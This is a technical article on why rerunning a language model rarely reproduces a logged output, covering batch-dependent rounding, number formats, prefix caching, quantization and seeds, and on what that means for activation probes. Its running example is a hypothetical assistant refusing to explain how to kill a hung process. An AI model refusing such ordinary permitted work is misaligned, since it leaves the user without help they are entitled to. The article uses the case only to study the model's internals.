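# Reproducing language model outputs so that activation analyses describe the behaviour observed

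## What a saved output records and what a later run can recover

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in small steps. At each step it computes many numbers that never appear in the text, and interpretability researchers study those numbers to find out how the model arrives at what it writes. They mostly work with activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one position in the text. Activations take up far more storage than text. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces about 260 kilobytes of activations for every word or so that it handles, counting one vector per layer at 16 bits per number, while the word itself takes up a few bytes. So researchers often save only the output and compute the activations later, in a second run that may not match the first.

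Suppose a programmer asks an assistant how to kill a process that has stopped responding, and the assistant replies that it can't help with that. The log contains only the question and the refusal. A week later, a researcher reads the exchange and suspects that the word "kill" led the model to represent the question as a request for help with violence. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, could test this suspicion, but the log contains no activations. The researcher therefore has to run the model again, and the new activations may correspond to the refusal in the log, something slightly different, or another answer altogether.

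### From tokens to an answer

Language models operate on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller word pieces, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and a log may hold the text, the token numbers or both.

One execution of the network, from tokens to predictions, is a forward pass. It starts by looking up a vector for each token and then sends the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that they usually credit to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the notation of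 *From Directions to Cones* (2025), with the position written as $t$, layer $l$ does the following:

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(l)} = x_t^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:t}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_t^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_t^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_t^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_t^{(l)}$ is the activation at position $t$ at the start of layer $l$, and $x_{1:t}^{(l)}$ denotes the activations at positions 1 to $t$. Attention at position $t$ therefore uses only that position and earlier ones. A transformer with this restriction is called causal.

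After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at each position by a matrix to get the logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The logits at position $t$ score candidates for the token at position $t+1$, which is easy to get wrong when lining up activations with text. If the programmer's question fills positions 1 to 20, the model produces the first token of the refusal from the vector at position 20, the last position of the question. That first token is then the input at position 21.

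A decoding method then chooses a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws from the distribution, using a temperature setting that controls how often less probable tokens are chosen and a seed that starts the random number generator. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found that greedy decoding often gives different answers across runs, although in theory it should give the same answer every time. They also found that fixing the seed does not solve the problem.

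The model first processes all the prompt tokens in parallel (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time, with a forward pass for each (decode). Attention needs only a key vector and a value vector from each earlier position, and a program can store these in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them at each step. The stored vectors stay valid for the rest of the answer because the causal restriction prevents later tokens from changing the vectors at earlier positions.

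### Why one program writes and another one measures

The program that generates the answer is usually a serving engine, built to handle many users' requests at high speed. vLLM is a popular open-source example. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), which introduced vLLM, reported two to four times the throughput of the best systems at the time, achieved by storing the KV cache in small blocks so that almost no memory is wasted. This kind of speed reduces access to the model's internals. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) explains that turning off features that were programmable during development can make inference much cheaper.

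*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes two obstacles to reading activations inside such an engine. First, a single forward pass mixes pieces of prompts with single decode tokens from many requests, and the rows belonging to each request change at every step. Second, the engine's standard extension points expose the final logits but not the intermediate activations.

Research libraries make activations easy to read, but they run slowly. Hugging Face Transformers runs the model inside the researcher's own Python program, where a few lines of code can copy out the vectors of any layer. TransformerLens re-implements many model architectures with a named access point at each step of the computation. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in that reads activations inside vLLM, was much faster than both in a test by its developers, who generated 1,000 completions with a 30-billion-parameter model and extracted one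 layer's activations for every token. It finished 8.1 times faster than Transformers and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, on the cluster for which they had optimised it. The developers intend it to replace researchers' habit of generating text with vLLM and then switching to Transformers to examine activations.

That habit is the usual reason for the second run, though not the only one. Plug-ins of this kind do not help with a log that already exists, and the researcher in the example did not know the refusal would be interesting until it had happened.

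### Why the order of addition matters

Switching from one program to another can change the results because computers round when they add numbers, and how they round depends on the number format. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a mantissa that holds its digits. *Leveraging the bfloat16 Artificial Intelligence Datatype For Higher-Precision Computations* (Henry, Tang and Heinecke, 2019) compares float32, bfloat16 and float16, the three formats that matter most for language models. Bfloat16 has the same exponent size as float32 but far fewer digits, while float16 has more digits than bfloat16 but a smaller range.

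| Format | Exponent bits | Stored mantissa bits | Largest value | Step between neighbouring numbers just above 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00003 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.25 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 |

With a step of 2, bfloat16 has no way to write 257. Take the sum of 256, 1 and 1. The exact value of 256 + 1 lies halfway between the neighbours 256 and 258, and the standard rule for such ties, as *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) sets out, is to pick the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is even. That is 256. Adding the other 1 runs into the same tie and gives 256 again. Now start with the small numbers: 1 + 1 is 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which bfloat16 can write exactly. So

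$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

The example is somewhat simplified. Henry and colleagues point out that matrix multiplication hardware typically multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in float32, where these sums would come out right. But float32 has the same problem with larger numbers. It cannot represent 16,777,217, so the same error occurs if 16,777,216 replaces 256 in the example. And when a program stores the result of a long float32 sum in bfloat16, a tiny discrepancy in the sum can change which bfloat16 value it rounds to.

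A forward pass contains an enormous number of such sums, some with thousands of terms. The order in which the terms are added depends on the kernel, the program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). Kernels divide long sums into pieces so that many parts of the chip can work at once, and not all kernels divide them the same way.

### What an activation depends on

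The two layer equations are enough to work out what an activation can depend on. Before the first layer, the vector at position $t$ comes from the token at $t$ and its place in the sequence. Suppose that, at some layer, every vector depends only on the tokens up to its own position. The layer then combines vectors from positions 1 to $t$ to make the next vector at $t$, and this one too can depend only on tokens up to $t$. The same step carries the property through the whole stack. On a real machine there is one more dependence, on how the sums were ordered and rounded. Writing $\theta$ for the weights, $s_1, \dots, s_t$ for the tokens and $C$ for the serving configuration,

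$$x_t^{(l)} = F_l(\theta,\; s_1, \dots, s_t,\; C).$$

The serving configuration is everything besides weights and tokens that affects the numbers: the software and its kernels, the type and number of GPUs, the precision, the cache settings and the batch, which is the set of requests the engine processes together. The batch matters because common kernels are not batch-invariant, so a request's numbers can depend on which other requests are processed with it and how many. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that existing serving frameworks can produce different outputs from identical inputs when the batch size or the number of GPUs sharing each layer changes, even with greedy decoding. The relation holds for an ordinary causal transformer run without intervention; a few kinds of model and setting need extra terms.

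The formula does not include the seed or temperature. Sampling determines which token comes next, but once that token is in the sequence, how it was chosen has no further effect on the activations. The formula also excludes tokens after $t$, so the later words of a refusal do not affect the activations at earlier positions. A researcher with a log can therefore run the question and the finished refusal through the model together in one parallel pass.

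A rerun with the same weights can differ from the original in two ways. The tokens may differ, which is text divergence, or the tokens may match while the configuration differs, which leaves small differences in the activations, called numerical noise. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, compared activations from pairs of runs at an early layer and found that the distances fell into two clusters. The difference between vectors was typically about 0.3 per cent of their length when the runs were processing the same token, and about as large as the vector itself when they were processing different tokens.

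Noise can also make the text diverge by swapping the ranking of two tokens that are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs on the same question that agreed until one gave "know" 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while the other gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The runs therefore chose different words, and every later step in each run followed from a different text. The split can come late. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a large Qwen model wrote about Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding. All the answers were identical for 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

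Once the text of two runs diverges, their contexts remain different even if later wording matches. The activation at position $t$ depends on the entire sequence up to $t$, so it can differ between the runs even when both are processing the same word at that position.

### Live capture, replay and regeneration

We can get activations for the refusal in three ways, which differ in how much of the formula they hold fixed. Suppose the server used greedy decoding in bfloat16 and the choice at position 20 was close, with probabilities of 48.1 per cent for "I", which began the refusal, and 47.9 per cent for "To", which would have begun a helpful answer.

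Live capture means saving the activations during the run that produces the output. The system in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) does this by collecting vectors from each layer within the same cached forward pass that generates the text. Because there is only one run, neither text divergence nor numerical noise can make the saved activations differ from those that produced the output. The vector saved at position 20 is the same one that put "I" ahead of "To" by a fifth of a percentage point. However, recording must be switched on before the programmer asks the question.

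In a replay, also known as teacher forcing, the researcher feeds the logged tokens back through the model and saves the activations without sampling anything new. If the log preserves the exact tokens, the text cannot diverge, but numerical noise is still likely. vLLM computed most of the refusal in decode steps, one token at a time and in a batch with other people's requests, whereas the replay processes all of it in a single prefill, perhaps in Transformers and on another type of GPU. Even within one engine, as Thinking Machines explain, a kernel may add numbers up differently for the thousandth token of a sequence when 999 tokens are already in the cache than when all thousand arrive together.

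The margin at position 20 is so thin that the replayed logits could easily put "To" first. The vectors from position 21 onwards would still belong to the refusal, because the replay takes each next token from the log. But in that case, greedy decoding from the replayed vector at position 20 would have produced a helpful answer. A probe for harmful requests might well return almost the same score on either version of that vector. An explanation of why "I" beat "To" would be less reliable, because the difference it has to account for is smaller than the noise.

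Regeneration means giving the model the same prompt, letting it write a new output and saving the activations from that run. Both problems can arise. If rounding changes the token chosen at position 20, the model explains how to end the process, and the activations from position 21 onwards come from a helpful answer that the programmer never received. If the server had been sampling instead, rounding would matter little, because without the original random draws about half of all regenerations would start with "To" anyway.

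Only the generated positions are affected, though. Both runs process the same 20 prompt tokens, so at those positions a regeneration, like a replay, differs from the original run only by numerical noise. A regeneration will therefore do about as well as a replay for testing whether the model represented the question as a request for help with violence by the question's last token, whatever the model goes on to write. For studying what happened inside the model halfway through the refusal, a regeneration is useful only if it produced the same tokens up to that point. Checking this requires a record of the tokens from both runs. Khatri's extraction runs had not logged their tokens, but they had stored the logits. Taking the highest logit at each generated position could still recover the tokens because the decoding was greedy, but this would not have worked with sampled text.

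## Why the same request can give different outputs

Suppose the log contains a refusal, but when the researcher sends the programmer's question to the same model again, it gives instructions for ending the process. The sampling settings are the easiest thing to check, and any temperature above zero is enough to explain the difference.

### Random sampling and what a seed fixes

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe Gumbel-max sampling, the method that most modern inference engines use, including vLLM. The engine starts with the logits, writing $\ell_i$ for the logit of token $i$. Optional filters first remove unlikely tokens: top-k keeps only the $k$ highest logits, and top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. For every remaining token the engine then draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and turns it into a value $z_i$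 from the Gumbel distribution. It multiplies $z_i$ by the temperature $T$, adds the result to the logit, and outputs the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T z_i), \qquad z_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i).$$

This picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The token with the highest total is the one with the lowest value of $(-\ln u_i)\,e^{-\ell_i/T}$. This value is distributed like the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate $e^{\ell_i/T}$. The chance that event $i$ comes first is its share of the total rate, $e^{\ell_i/T} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}$, which is the token's softmax probability.

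At position 20 of the refusal, "I" had a probability of 48.1 per cent and "To" had 47.9. Logits of 12.004 and 12.000 would give about that ratio. If the temperature is 1 and the random draws are 0.30 for "I" and 0.70 for "To", the Gumbel values are −0.19 and 1.03. Adding these to the logits gives totals of 11.82 and 13.03, so the answer begins with "To" if no other token scores higher.

A rerun with the same seed adds the same random values, −0.19 and 1.03, so "To" again scores more than a point higher, and a rounding difference of a few hundredths in the logits can't change that. Sampling with a known seed can therefore be more stable than greedy decoding at a position like this one. It can also be less stable, when the random values bring the scores of two tokens close together even though their logits were far apart. At temperature zero, the random term vanishes and the seed has no effect.

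The seed does not fix the logits, which still depend on the serving configuration. Karvonen and colleagues compared the tokens a provider had sampled with the tokens a reference copy of the model would pick, given the same seed and preceding text. Over 98 per cent matched. That is enough for checking whether a provider ran the model it promised, which was their purpose, but much less adequate for reproducing a whole answer. If 2 per cent of tokens failed to match, independently of one another, only about 13 per cent of 100-token answers would match to the end, and after the first mismatch a regeneration continues from a different text.

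A seed also helps only if the rerun uses the random numbers in the same way. A different sampling method would turn the same numbers into different tokens. If an engine keeps one random-number generator for each slot in the batch, the tokens might also change when the request lands in a different slot. *BlockLock* (2026) mentions a system called CoRun that avoids this by tying the generator's state to the request.

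### Server load and the order of additions

Greedy decoding removes the random draws, but outputs still vary. A common explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and the unpredictable order in which they finish determines the order of addition. Thinking Machines argued in September 2025 that this explanation is mostly wrong. The version they quote appears word for word in the paper by Yuan and colleagues.

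Threads can affect a sum in this way when a kernel uses atomic additions, which let many cores add to the same number in whatever order they finish. But according to Thinking Machines, a typical forward pass contains no atomic additions, because kernels can combine partial sums in other ways with almost no loss of speed. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and all the results were bitwise identical.

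They instead attribute the differences to the size of the batch. When a batch has many rows, a kernel can have each core compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each long sum between several cores and combines the parts afterwards. With the earlier sum of 256, 1 and 1, a single core working from left to right gets 256, while two cores get 258 if one of them adds the 1s first. The batch size can also change which hardware instruction does the multiplying, and each instruction may add in a different order. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that engines also use the batch to choose between kernels, and two kernels can round the same sum differently.

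A server that received the same requests at the same moments would therefore produce the same outputs every time. But a user controls only one of those requests. The others determine how busy the server is, which changes the batch size and, in turn, the rounding.

Thinking Machines ran Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", at temperature zero with thinking mode off, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The completions first diverged at token 103, where they split into two versions, and the other splits came later. When the team switched to kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical, which is strong evidence that the batch caused the differences.

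*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) reports another experiment that changed the same setting. Eight concurrent senders submitted 70 prompts to a dedicated server. The output varied on 58 of the prompts with ordinary kernels. With batch-invariant kernels, all 350 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those the server produced when handling one request at a time.

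The shape of the computation can change even without other requests. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B in bfloat16, to generate greedy answers of up to 128 tokens to 150 prompts, one prompt at a time and one token per pass. They then repeated this in three other ways. Running four prompts together changed 69 per cent of the answers. Padding the prompt with filler tokens to a round length changed 68 per cent. Speculative decoding, in which the engine quickly guesses several tokens and has the model check them all in one pass, changed 60 per cent, although in exact arithmetic it would change none. When they repeated the original procedure on 60 of the prompts, every answer was the same.

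They also found that the logits change in jumps as a pass covers more tokens. Passes over two and three tokens gave identical logits, as did passes over four, five and six, but a pass over a single token never matched any wider pass. We would expect this pattern if the software switches kernels at certain sizes. Two runs with different batch sizes may therefore match exactly, so reproducing an output on a lightly loaded server is little evidence that it will reproduce under heavier load.

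The older explanation does hold for some fine-tuned models. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights alone, and vLLM's standard kernel for those matrices uses atomic additions. In *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction*, Balusamy and Mohan (2026) ran such a kernel repeatedly on identical inputs, and its output differed in 97.6 per cent of comparisons. When they repeatedly generated answers to maths word problems with greedy decoding, one request at a time, the text changed in 17.3 per cent of comparisons. They traced one change to a single number in the eighth layer. It differed between runs by about 0.0000001, but the two values lay on either side of a bfloat16 rounding boundary. Changing only that number altered the 36th token and turned a correct 7 into an incorrect 8.

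### Near-ties

Most rounding differences don't change the text. They change the chosen token only if the two highest logits are close enough for rounding to reverse their order, and how close they must be depends on the number format. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, while neighbouring float16 values are about 0.0078 apart.

Suppose exact arithmetic would give token A a logit of 12.040 and token B a logit of 12.020. The nearest bfloat16 values are 12.0625 for A and 12 for B, so A wins. A second run adds the terms in a different order and gets 12.028 for A and 12.033 for B before the final rounding. The boundary between 12 and 12.0625 is 12.03125, so A now rounds down, B rounds up, and B wins. In float16, the error from the order of addition would be about eight times smaller, so the second run would give roughly 12.0385 and 12.0216. These round to the same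 float16 values as the exact logits, so A still wins.

| Run | Logit of A before rounding | Logit of B before rounding | A as stored | B as stored | Chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, run 1 | 12.040 | 12.020 | 12.0625 | 12.0000 | A |
| bfloat16, run 2 | 12.028 | 12.033 | 12.0000 | 12.0625 | B |
| float16, run 1 | 12.0400 | 12.0200 | 12.0391 | 12.0234 | A |
| float16, run 2 | 12.0385 | 12.0216 | 12.0391 | 12.0234 | A |

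Float16 has three more mantissa bits than bfloat16, so its rounding is $2^3 = 8$ times finer. Consistent with this, Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batching in six model families and found it 8.00 times larger in bfloat16 than in float16.

*Tree Speculative Decoding with In-Call KV Repair on a Commercial Static-Graph NPU* (2026) describes such a flip between two runs of a model. The top two logits were 0.0625 apart in both runs, but the two tokens had swapped places. The "know" and "have" example from Yuan and colleagues looks similar when the probabilities are converted back to logits. In one run "know" led by about 0.125, and in the other the two words were practically tied.

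Bfloat16 stores larger logits in coarser steps. Between 16 and 32, adjacent values are 0.125 apart, so many pairs of tokens get exactly the same logit, and the software has to break the tie by a rule unrelated to the text, such as choosing the token with the lower ID. Balusamy and Mohan took the KV caches from two runs that had diverged and continued from each with the same repeatable kernel. With one cache, "There" and "Each" both had a logit of 21.75 and the model wrote "There". With the other, the logit for "There" was one step lower, at 21.625, and the model wrote "Each".

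Khan and Kumar R examined all 296 places where one of their alternative methods first departed from the original text. The two leading tokens were exactly tied at 39 per cent of these places, compared with 1.5 per cent of all positions, and the gap between them was never above 0.375. The kind of text also matters, because some answers contain more near-ties. Speculative decoding changed 41 per cent of the answers to maths word problems but 81 per cent of the answers to a set of easy science questions, where gaps of 0.25 or less were almost twice as common.

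Rounding is less likely to change a short or tightly constrained output. *BlockLock* reports that a change in the batch altered the generated function call for only 2 of 188 requests. A server may therefore reproduce a log of one-word labels exactly, even if it almost never reproduces a long chain of reasoning.

### Number format and hardware

In June 2025, Yuan and colleagues published the largest comparison of hardware settings so far. They used vLLM to run four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Two were reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Each model answered every question from five sets of maths and programming problems under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The researchers tested all 12 configurations in bfloat16, float16 and float32, always with greedy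 decoding.

On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the results for one reasoning model and one ordinary chat model were as follows.

| Format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: problems with differing outputs | Average position of the first difference | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: problems with differing outputs | Average position of the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 99.6% | token 65 | 77.6% | token 38 |
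| float16 | 86.0% | token 395 | 36.0% | token 285 |
| float32 | 5.8% | token 1,826 | 9.2% | token 1,510 |

These percentages count a problem as divergent if any of its 12 outputs differs from the others, so a single rerun is less likely than that to differ from a given original. Even so, hardly any long bfloat16 answers were the same across all 12 configurations. For the reasoning model in float32, the paper's main text gives 2.2 per cent, but its detailed results give 5.8 per cent.

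The differences also affected scores on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. Across the configurations, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32. Because the set is so small, each changed answer moves the score by more than three points. Answer length also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in bfloat16.

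The choice of GPU mattered much less than the number format. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the most likely token varied between configurations before the outputs diverged. For the reasoning model on MATH500 in bfloat16, the standard deviation was 0.39 percentage points on the A100 and 0.36 on the L40S. In float16, both figures were about seven times smaller. Adding GPUs can change the results because each GPU computes part of a sum and the parts are then combined. On the L40S, four GPUs usually gave more variation than two, but on the A100 the pattern was inconsistent. Larger batches gave slightly less variation than smaller ones. Switching hardware is therefore not a reliable fix. A rerun is most likely to match if it uses the same GPU type and count as the original, or if both runs use float32, which is rarely an option for an existing log.

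### Competition for experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can accept at once, so an expert may have no room for a token because it has already accepted tokens from other people's requests. Karvonen and colleagues list this among the reasons why outputs depend on the batch. Unlike the effect of changing the order of additions, this effect would remain even if computers added without rounding. This is one of the cases in which the formula for an activation needs an extra term, because the activation depends on the text of other requests.

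Models without such a limit can still switch experts because of rounding. The router picks the experts with the highest scores, so when two experts nearly tie, a tiny rounding difference can send the token through different weights and become a large difference. The Qwen model in the Feynman test is a mixture-of-experts model, and it became fully repeatable with batch-invariant kernels, so competition for places evidently did not cause its outputs to vary.

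### Reused caches and quantized weights

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) identifies batch size as the factor that makes a model's output vary on a single GPU. Prefix caching can also change the output, even on a private server that handles one request at a time. When a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, most engines reuse the keys and values they stored for those tokens. This saves a lot of time with AI agents, which send their whole growing transcript back to the model at every step. However, the stored keys and values may come from decode steps, whereas a server without them would compute the same positions in one large prefill, and the two computations can round differently.

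In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) measured how often prefix caching changes what an agent does. The 80 test tasks came from a benchmark in which a model calls tools over several turns, and each task took about ten requests. Decoding was greedy, the seed was fixed and the server handled one request at a time. Patodiya tried ten combinations of model, engine and weight format, using vLLM and llama.cpp, an engine popular for running models on personal computers, and ran each combination on all the tasks twice with prefix caching and twice without.

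Without caching, the second run matched the first in all 800 cases, down to the log-probability of every token. This supports Thinking Machines' view that the forward pass is repeatable when nothing around it changes. With caching, between 36.2 and 91.2 per cent of the episodes differed from the uncached ones, depending on the combination.

Much of that range came from quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. For Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp, caching changed 36.2 per cent of episodes with 16-bit weights and 75.0 per cent with 4-bit weights. Those figures come from one task order, and the cache's contents depend on the tasks already run. Patodiya therefore repeated the comparison with ten random orders, each on a freshly started server.

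| Weights | Episodes changed by caching, original order | Episodes changed, average of ten random orders | Typical change in the gap between the top two logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 36.2% | 37.4% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 61.3% | 59.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 75.0% | 82.5% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.5% | 77.1% | 0.14 |

Quantization could have this effect either by creating more near-ties or by making the noise larger. The measurements support larger noise. Near-ties were only about 1.2 times as common with 3-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, but caching changed the gap between the top two logits by 4.9 times as much on average. Patodiya then converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file, which kept their rounded values but allowed them to run on the ordinary 16-bit kernels. With this file, caching changed 33.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 81.9 per cent for the 4-bit version on the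 same orderings. The extra instability therefore comes mainly from llama.cpp's arithmetic for quantized weights. The kernels for quantized weights round the activations to 8 bits and switch method when a pass covers more than eight tokens, but the experiment did not establish which of these causes the instability. Other engines may well behave differently.

Patodiya accepts that cached and uncached runs differ because they do different arithmetic, but a further test traces the unpredictability to the unknown state of the cache. When the server started each maths problem from a known cache state, the cached answers repeated exactly and so did the uncached ones. The two sets still disagreed with each other on 2 of 100 problems with 16-bit weights and on 43 of 100 with 4-bit weights. The request and the cache together fully determined the server's behaviour, but the cache is not part of the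 request and few people record it.

By default, llama.cpp also has a second cache, which keeps whole earlier conversations in the computer's main memory. When a new request arrives, llama.cpp looks there for the most similar conversation. Repeating a cached run of the 4-bit model changed 31 of the 80 episodes with this second cache on, but only one with it off. That was the first episode, which had started from an empty cache in the original run.

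Single questions are more stable than agent tasks. With 16-bit weights, caching changed the text of 3.5 per cent of maths answers and 37.4 per cent of agent episodes. An agent makes many successive requests, and one changed token can alter a tool call, which alters the tool's reply and everything after it. The rate for single questions also depends on the engine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that turning on prefix caching in a recent version of vLLM changed 34 to 47 per cent of answers to the same kind of maths problem. Neither source found a clear effect on average accuracy. In Patodiya's data, 20 answers changed between right and wrong, of which 13 were right only with caching and 7 only without it. A benchmark average can therefore stay steady even when the answer a researcher wants to explain appears in only some runs.

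Higher precision helps here as well. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compared continuations from a live cache with those from a fresh prefill of the same tokens, for 200 problems. In bfloat16, the two caches were never bitwise identical. The next token still always matched, and texts that diverged typically did so 88 tokens later. In float32, the caches still differed slightly, but no text changed.

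### Changes on the provider's side

All of this assumes that the weights are the same, which only someone who runs the model can be sure of. Quantizing a model changes its weights and therefore its output, even when every kernel is repeatable. With caching off, Patodiya's 4-bit weights, converted to 16-bit, gave different results from the original 16-bit weights on 77 of 80 tasks. If a provider moved to a smaller format under the same model name, exact regeneration would be nearly hopeless.

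Repeating a request on a single day can miss changes that appear between days. The work on medical device documents tested 14 deployments of language models on two days, asking each for labels. For 13 of them, the labels differed no more between the days than within a day. For gemini-3.8-flash, the five runs on each day always agreed, but the labels for one or two prompts, depending on which of Google's two routes carried the request, changed from one day to the next. The model identifier stayed the same, and outsiders cannot tell whether Google had changed the weights, the software or the hardware.

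Bugs can also make the same request give different outputs. Karvonen and colleagues report that a fault in Anthropic's inference service prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled and went unnoticed for weeks. English prompts sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters as a result. They also cite tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which the tool calls from some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to those of a reference version. A later run on a repaired service, or on a correct local copy, might never reproduce outputs logged while the fault was present.

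The table lists the causes in the order to check them. The last column shows whether each cause can change while the request, including its seed and temperature, stays the same.

| Cause | What differs between the runs | Can it change with no change in the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The random draws | Yes without a seed; with one, only if the engine assigns the draws differently |
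| Batch size | The order of additions, or the kernel | Yes, with the load on the server |
| Atomic additions, as in vLLM's LoRA kernel | The order in which cores finish | Yes, even on an idle server |
| Padding | The shape of the computation | Yes, if the length depends on other requests |
| Speculative decoding | The number of tokens per pass | Yes, if the operator turns it on or off |
| Number format | The size of the rounding steps | Only if the operator changes it |
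| GPU type and number | The kernels and how they divide the sums | Yes, if the service uses mixed hardware |
| Limited places at experts | Which experts process a token | Yes, with the text of other requests |
| Prefix caching | Whether the engine reuses or recomputes earlier positions | Yes, with what the server handled before |
| Quantization | The weights and the kernels | Only if the operator changes it |
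| Updates and bugs | Possibly anything, including the weights | Yes, and the model's name may stay the same |

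## How much the differences change an activation analysis

By the time the researcher finds the refusal in the log, the batch it ran in and the contents of the cache may be unknown. That matters only if the batch or cache could have changed the result, which here is the probe's classification of whether the model took the question as a request for help with violence. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri measured how often probes' classifications change between runs and found that this depended mostly on whether the two runs had produced the same text.

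### A test with 768 probes

Khatri tested three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on text messages, sentences from film reviews, and questions from a truthfulness test. Each model processed each text nine times, once for every combination of batch size (4, 8 or 16) and precision (float32, bfloat16 or float16), and generated 20 tokens each time with greedy decoding. Khatri saved activations at four depths (after the third layer, and halfway, three-quarters and all of the way through the stack) and at four positions: the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

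The probes learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, or spam from ordinary messages. A third of them were linear, meaning that they compare a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation with a threshold. The rest were small neural networks with one to three hidden layers. Khatri trained each probe on activations at batch size 4 in one numerical precision, then tested it on activations from the other configurations. Khatri discarded 96 of the original 864 probes because they came from Gemma's float16 runs, in which numbers had overflowed. This left 768 probes.

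### The size of the noise

To compare two runs on the same text, Khatri divided the length of the difference between their activations by the length of the first activation:

$$d = \frac{\lVert x_a - x_b \rVert}{\lVert x_a \rVert}.$$

The table gives the median of $d$ at the last prompt token, where both runs have read exactly the same tokens.

| What differs between the runs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
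|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in float32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005% |
| Batch size, in float16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | overflow |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.49% |
| Float32 against bfloat16 | 1.0% | 0.85% | 0.44% |

The last row isolates the effect of precision only for Gemma, because the two larger models needed a bigger GPU for float32. For Gemma, changing the batch size within bfloat16 moved the activations slightly further than switching from float32 to bfloat16. This can happen because two bfloat16 runs each have their own rounding errors, while a float32 run has almost none. If those errors were independent and equally large, the distance between the two bfloat16 runs would be $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times the distance from either to float32. The measured ratio was 1.1, so the runs probably share some of their error.

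The noise does not grow as the batch size moves further from the original. Activations at batch sizes 4 and 16 differed about as much as those at 4 and 8, as if the rounding errors at each batch size were independent. The noise also does not grow much with depth, and the later layers were typically 1.6 times as noisy as the third.

Batches of 4 to 16 are small for a commercial server, which may also split a model across several GPUs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) suggests that the small batches may matter little. In a small Qwen model, the size of the noise varied by only 3 per cent between batch sizes of 2 and 64, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics. Input length mattered more in the same study. With inputs of 256 tokens, batching changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54 per cent of positions, but with inputs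 of 512 tokens it changed none at any batch size tested, so someone who tested only the longer inputs would wrongly conclude that batching had no effect. Khatri padded every text to 128 tokens, so the zeros in the float32 row may not hold for other lengths or other GPUs.

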